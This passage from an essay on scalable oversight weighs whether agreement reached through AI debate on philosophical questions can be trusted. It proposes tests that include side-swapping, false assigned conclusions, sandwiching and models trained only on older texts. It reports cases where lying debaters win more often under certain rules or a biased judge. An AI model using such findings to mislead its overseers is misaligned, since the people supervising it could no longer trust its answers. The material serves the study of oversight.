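Suppose developers find a judge free of the shared faults, so that the second row matches the first at 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. True agreement rises to 0.38 and unfounded agreement falls to 0.24, so agreement is now true about 61 per cent of the time.

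If the old judge stays and the debaters' work improves instead, so that the first row becomes 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, agreement is true only about 48 per cent of the time. The judge matters more under these weights because shared faults are the most likely explanation and their row has the most room for improvement. Shared faults also produce more than half of all unfounded agreement.

Other questions need different weights. The second row of the next table uses weights of 0.50, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20 for a question that few people have studied. The third row uses weights of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30 for the question about the couple whose child would have a life barely worth living. Each figure in the table is the chance that an agreed answer is true.

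| Question | Original chances | Better judge | Better labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 38% | 61% | 48% |
| Question few people have studied | 55% | 61% | 71% |
| The couple's case | 28% | 46% | 34% |

Labour matters more for the little-studied question. If the last two weights stay at 0.20 each, the two improvements help about equally when poor working conditions have a weight of 0.39 and shared faults have a weight of 0.21. In the couple's case, neither improvement makes agreement more likely to be true than not, because most of the weight is on explanations that neither improvement addresses.

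Better judges already exist for some questions. When Carro and colleagues used weighted voting to combine several people's judgements of claims about science and technology, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. These results don't show how to find a better judge for debates about free will.

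### Five tests, cheapest first

A test is useful to the extent that true agreement passes it more often than unfounded agreement does. If a is the chance that true agreement passes and b the chance that unfounded agreement passes, then after a pass in the main example

chance that the agreement is true = 0.2225a / (0.2225a + 0.3625b)

If a and b are equal, the chance stays at 38 per cent, however impressive the test looks. The tests below run from one that needs only a few extra debates to one that needs new models, so a clear failure early on can make the later tests unnecessary.

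#### Swap the sides and the speaking order

Researchers should run each debate four times, so that each debater argues each side once speaking first and once speaking second. They should trust the result slightly more if the same answer wins all four debates, and much less if the winning answer changes with the speaking order or with which debater defends it.

The order of moves can matter even in a very simple debate. In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the honest program won 90.4 per cent of the time when it moved second and 87.4 per cent when it moved first. The gap was much larger when the lying program did not have to name its digit in advance. The honest program then won 81.5 per cent of the time moving second and 67.4 per cent moving first.

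*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* ran a version of this test on its moral and other contested questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in all but one pairing of models. In other debates, both sides wrote each turn at the same time, and the judge saw the arguments in both orders. The judge ruled on each question 24 times in this format, and gave its more frequent answer 84.5 per cent of the time on average. A judge who tossed a coin each time would average about 58 per cent.

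This consistency is less reassuring than it looks. No people judged the debates, and the researchers suggest that the judge's existing opinions contributed a lot to it. They had also started with 300 questions and dropped every one on which any debating model changed its answer when the wording changed, which may have removed many of the most finely balanced questions.

Asking similar judges for their opinions beforehand would help here too. If 85 per cent of them already favour the winning answer, its repeated success adds almost no evidence for it. Swapping can reveal an effect of order or skill but not prejudice, because a prejudiced judge prefers the same answer in every arrangement.

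#### Repeat the debate with separately trained models

The next step is to replace the debaters with models from other developers while keeping the same question and mix of judges. If the new pair reverses the result, the first verdict probably depended on something peculiar to the original debaters. Agreement deserves more trust if judges with opposite starting opinions still reach the same verdict for the same reason. Rahman and colleagues had their judges write a justification for each final verdict, and doing the same here would let researchers compare reasons as well as votes.

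How strongly a pass supports the agreement depends on how independent the new models are. The table shows the chance that the agreement is true after each result, assuming that true agreement survives the change 90 per cent of the time.

| New debaters | Unfounded agreement survives | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largely independent of the old ones | 45% of the time | 55% | 10% |
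| Likely to repeat the old ones' mistakes | 80% of the time | 41% | 23% |

The experiment on moral questions also included this kind of change, since its four debaters came from three developers. One debater, OpenAI's o3, won more than 70 per cent of its debates in the simultaneous format. The judge still tended to choose the same answer to a question whichever models were arguing, so the debaters' skill seems to have mattered less than the question or the judge's opinion of it.

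That result would mean more if the models had less in common. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, point out that modern language models are all closely related because they learned from the web, either directly or from the outputs of other models that did. Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so most repeats available today are probably closer to the second row of the table than to the first, and adding more repeats of that kind cannot rule out an error in the shared source.

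#### Assign a conclusion known to be false

We can test the judge directly with the earlier method of measuring how often provably false conclusions win. We should trust the judge more if they rarely win, and not at all if they win about half the time. Logic is a good source of examples because some bad arguments have persuaded intelligent people for centuries.

1. Necessarily, if someone knows today that you will lie tomorrow, you will lie tomorrow.
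2. Someone knows today that you will lie tomorrow.
3. So you will necessarily lie tomorrow.

The conclusion does not follow, but one debater has to argue that it does. The first premise makes only the link between knowing and lying necessary. Similarly, it is necessarily true that if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried, but it does not follow that Tom could never have married. A judge who regularly votes for the invalid argument, even after hearing this example, is unlikely to judge debates about free will well.

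The debater on the false side must try to win. Carro and colleagues worried that models trained to be truthful might end up making the same claim as their opponents in different words, so they required each debater to keep to a consistent general position. Without a rule like this, a half-hearted liar would make the judge look better than it is. The debater should also commit to its conclusion at the start. In the digit experiment, the honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time when the liar had to name its digit in advance, but only 74.4 per cent when it did not.

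Researchers should record which false conclusions win, as well as how many. When the judging program in that experiment was given random pixels, its errors were scattered over many digits, but successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. A 5, for instance, was easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused this, because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest debater could not disprove an 8 by pointing to an empty space where a line should be. If false conclusions in philosophy win mostly on one topic, the rules may likewise be preventing the best reply. A strict word limit, for example, could keep debaters from exposing errors that take a long time to explain.

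A judge can pass this test and still fail on a question like physicalism, where no debater has a proof to show.

#### Use questions that experts can answer and the judge cannot

In a sandwiching experiment, the AI system is more capable than the people supervising it but less capable than a group of experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed the method in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), building on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The method has four steps.

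1. Researchers choose a task that experts can do but non-experts cannot do reliably.
2. The non-experts try to get correct work out of the AI system, without any help from the experts or their writings.
3. They stop when they are confident that they have succeeded.
4. The experts check the results.

Researchers then improve the supervision method and repeat the process. They hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, since nobody will be able to correct the answers once AI systems surpass the experts. Cotra gives the example of medical advice. A model may have read more medical research than any doctor, along with a lot of nonsense, and people with no medical training have to get only the good advice out of it.

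The first experiment was simpler, with an existing answer key in place of experts. Participants talked to an unreliable chatbot and then answered multiple-choice questions. One set of questions came from specialised exams, and the other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words that participants had only five minutes to read. With the chatbot's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. These results come from only four people on each task. The researchers excluded a fifth on each because that person, unaided, already did better than the model and so didn't count as a non-expert.

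Participants in that study held ordinary conversations with the chatbot, not debates. Bowman and colleagues argue that debate suits the method especially well because it makes even a normally helpful model argue as strongly as it can for a wrong answer. A recent experiment by Carro and colleagues comes close to a sandwiching test of debate. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known technologies before judges who had no expertise in them. Debate improved the judges' accuracy, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after).

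They also tried a harder test, in which judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the judges had learned something general or had only picked the better side of one debate. Researchers could run the same test in ethics by showing people a debate about Push and then asking them about Drop.

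Philosophy has suitable questions for sandwiching. Specialists can say whether a proof about future populations is valid, whether an objection misreads Kant, or whether a supposedly new theory is an old one under another name. Researchers could put such questions to graduates in other subjects, who would judge debates between AIs that sometimes get the answers wrong. Trust in debate should rise if it brings the graduates close to the specialists' answers and they do better than they would by accepting the model's own answer. Trust should fall if they do no better than that, or are just as confident when they are wrong.

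Experts can also help write the questions. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025) describes a study that ran once a year from 2023 to 2025. One group wrote philosophical questions they thought would best distinguish human answers from AI answers. A second group and a current GPT model answered them, and the first group rated the anonymous answers by criteria they had agreed on. The study measures the quality of single answers, not whether a debate leads a judge to the right answer.

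Sandwiching fails where experts disagree. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion favour theism and most other philosophers do not, so neither group can supply the correct answer for a debate about whether a god exists. Researchers who tested debate on moral questions also found it hard to give debaters more knowledge than the judge, because it is unclear what a moral expert would know that the judge does not. A good result would therefore support trust in debates about proofs and texts, but much less trust in debates about which premise to accept.

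#### Try models trained only on older texts

The last test uses disputes that were open when a model's training texts were written but have since been settled. Owain Evans's talk *Vintage Large Language Models* compares this to backtesting in finance, where analysts test a trading strategy on past prices. For example, debaters trained only on texts written up to 1913 would argue about a question that was open then, and researchers would compare the verdict with what people found out later.

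Molyneux's problem is a suitable question. In the 1690s, John Locke discussed whether someone born blind who suddenly gained sight could tell a cube from a sphere just by looking. Locke thought not, and Leibniz disagreed. In 2011, researchers reported that children in India who had gained sight through surgery could not at first match shapes they saw with shapes they had felt. Many people have never heard of this result and could judge a debate on the question. One correct verdict would mean little, since a guess would be right half the time. But if researchers found 20 such disputes, guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time.

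Models of this kind exist, but they are weak. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one on books and records from 1700 to 1913. It got 27.9 per cent on a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing would get about 25. A modern model just over half its size got 51.6 per cent. *Chronologic* (2026) reports a wider gap on its knowledge questions. The conversational version of talkie, a model trained on texts from before 1931, scored 22.6 per cent, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Such comparisons are partly unfair to the old models. Levine and colleagues, who built talkie, found that removing questions nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved its shortfall on knowledge tests. Even so, a wrong verdict from debaters this weak might only show that they argue badly.

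A correct verdict might result from leaked information. Talkie had information about who was president of the United States in 1936 and about the United Nations. Modern material can get in through a wrong date in a library catalogue, a later editor's footnote, or the training that teaches the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to grade talkie's answers and another to practise conversation with it, and they accept that this made its behaviour less true to its period. Luo and colleagues were stricter and required every word in their model's practice answers, except for a short list of common words, to appear in the old passage on which the answer was based. Evans thinks some leakage is unavoidable, since the surviving texts are partly those that later generations thought worth keeping.

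Asking a current model to pretend that it is 1913 is no substitute. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens found in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) that examples of period prose were not enough to make a modern model write in the style of the period. Further training on old texts produced writing that fooled an automated judge, but people could still tell it from authentic period prose. Even a model that imitates the style of 1913 may have learned from later texts how the dispute ended.

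The published tests of talkie cover language, numbers, general knowledge and programming, not philosophical disputes. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is closer in method and describes a model trained on texts from before 1900 and then on contradictions in physics. In the nearest work on moral questions, *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made models to represent each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first and described each model's values by 19 measures. In one task, an AI system learns from the centuries in order and scores well if its values are close to those of later centuries.

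This would need two changes to work as a test of debate. The historical models all started from Llama 3, which was trained on modern texts, so a system could appear to predict the rejection of slavery when the answer was already in its training data. The scoring also treats later values as progress, so a system would gain points for predicting a moral mistake and lose them for rejecting it.

Trust should rise if capable debaters with clean training data usually reach the answer that later evidence supported, and for reasons that turned out to matter. It should fall if they regularly get such disputes wrong while doing well on other questions from the same period. But people settled Molyneux's problem by testing children who had just gained their sight, and no similar experiment could show whether an act can be wrong when it harms nobody.
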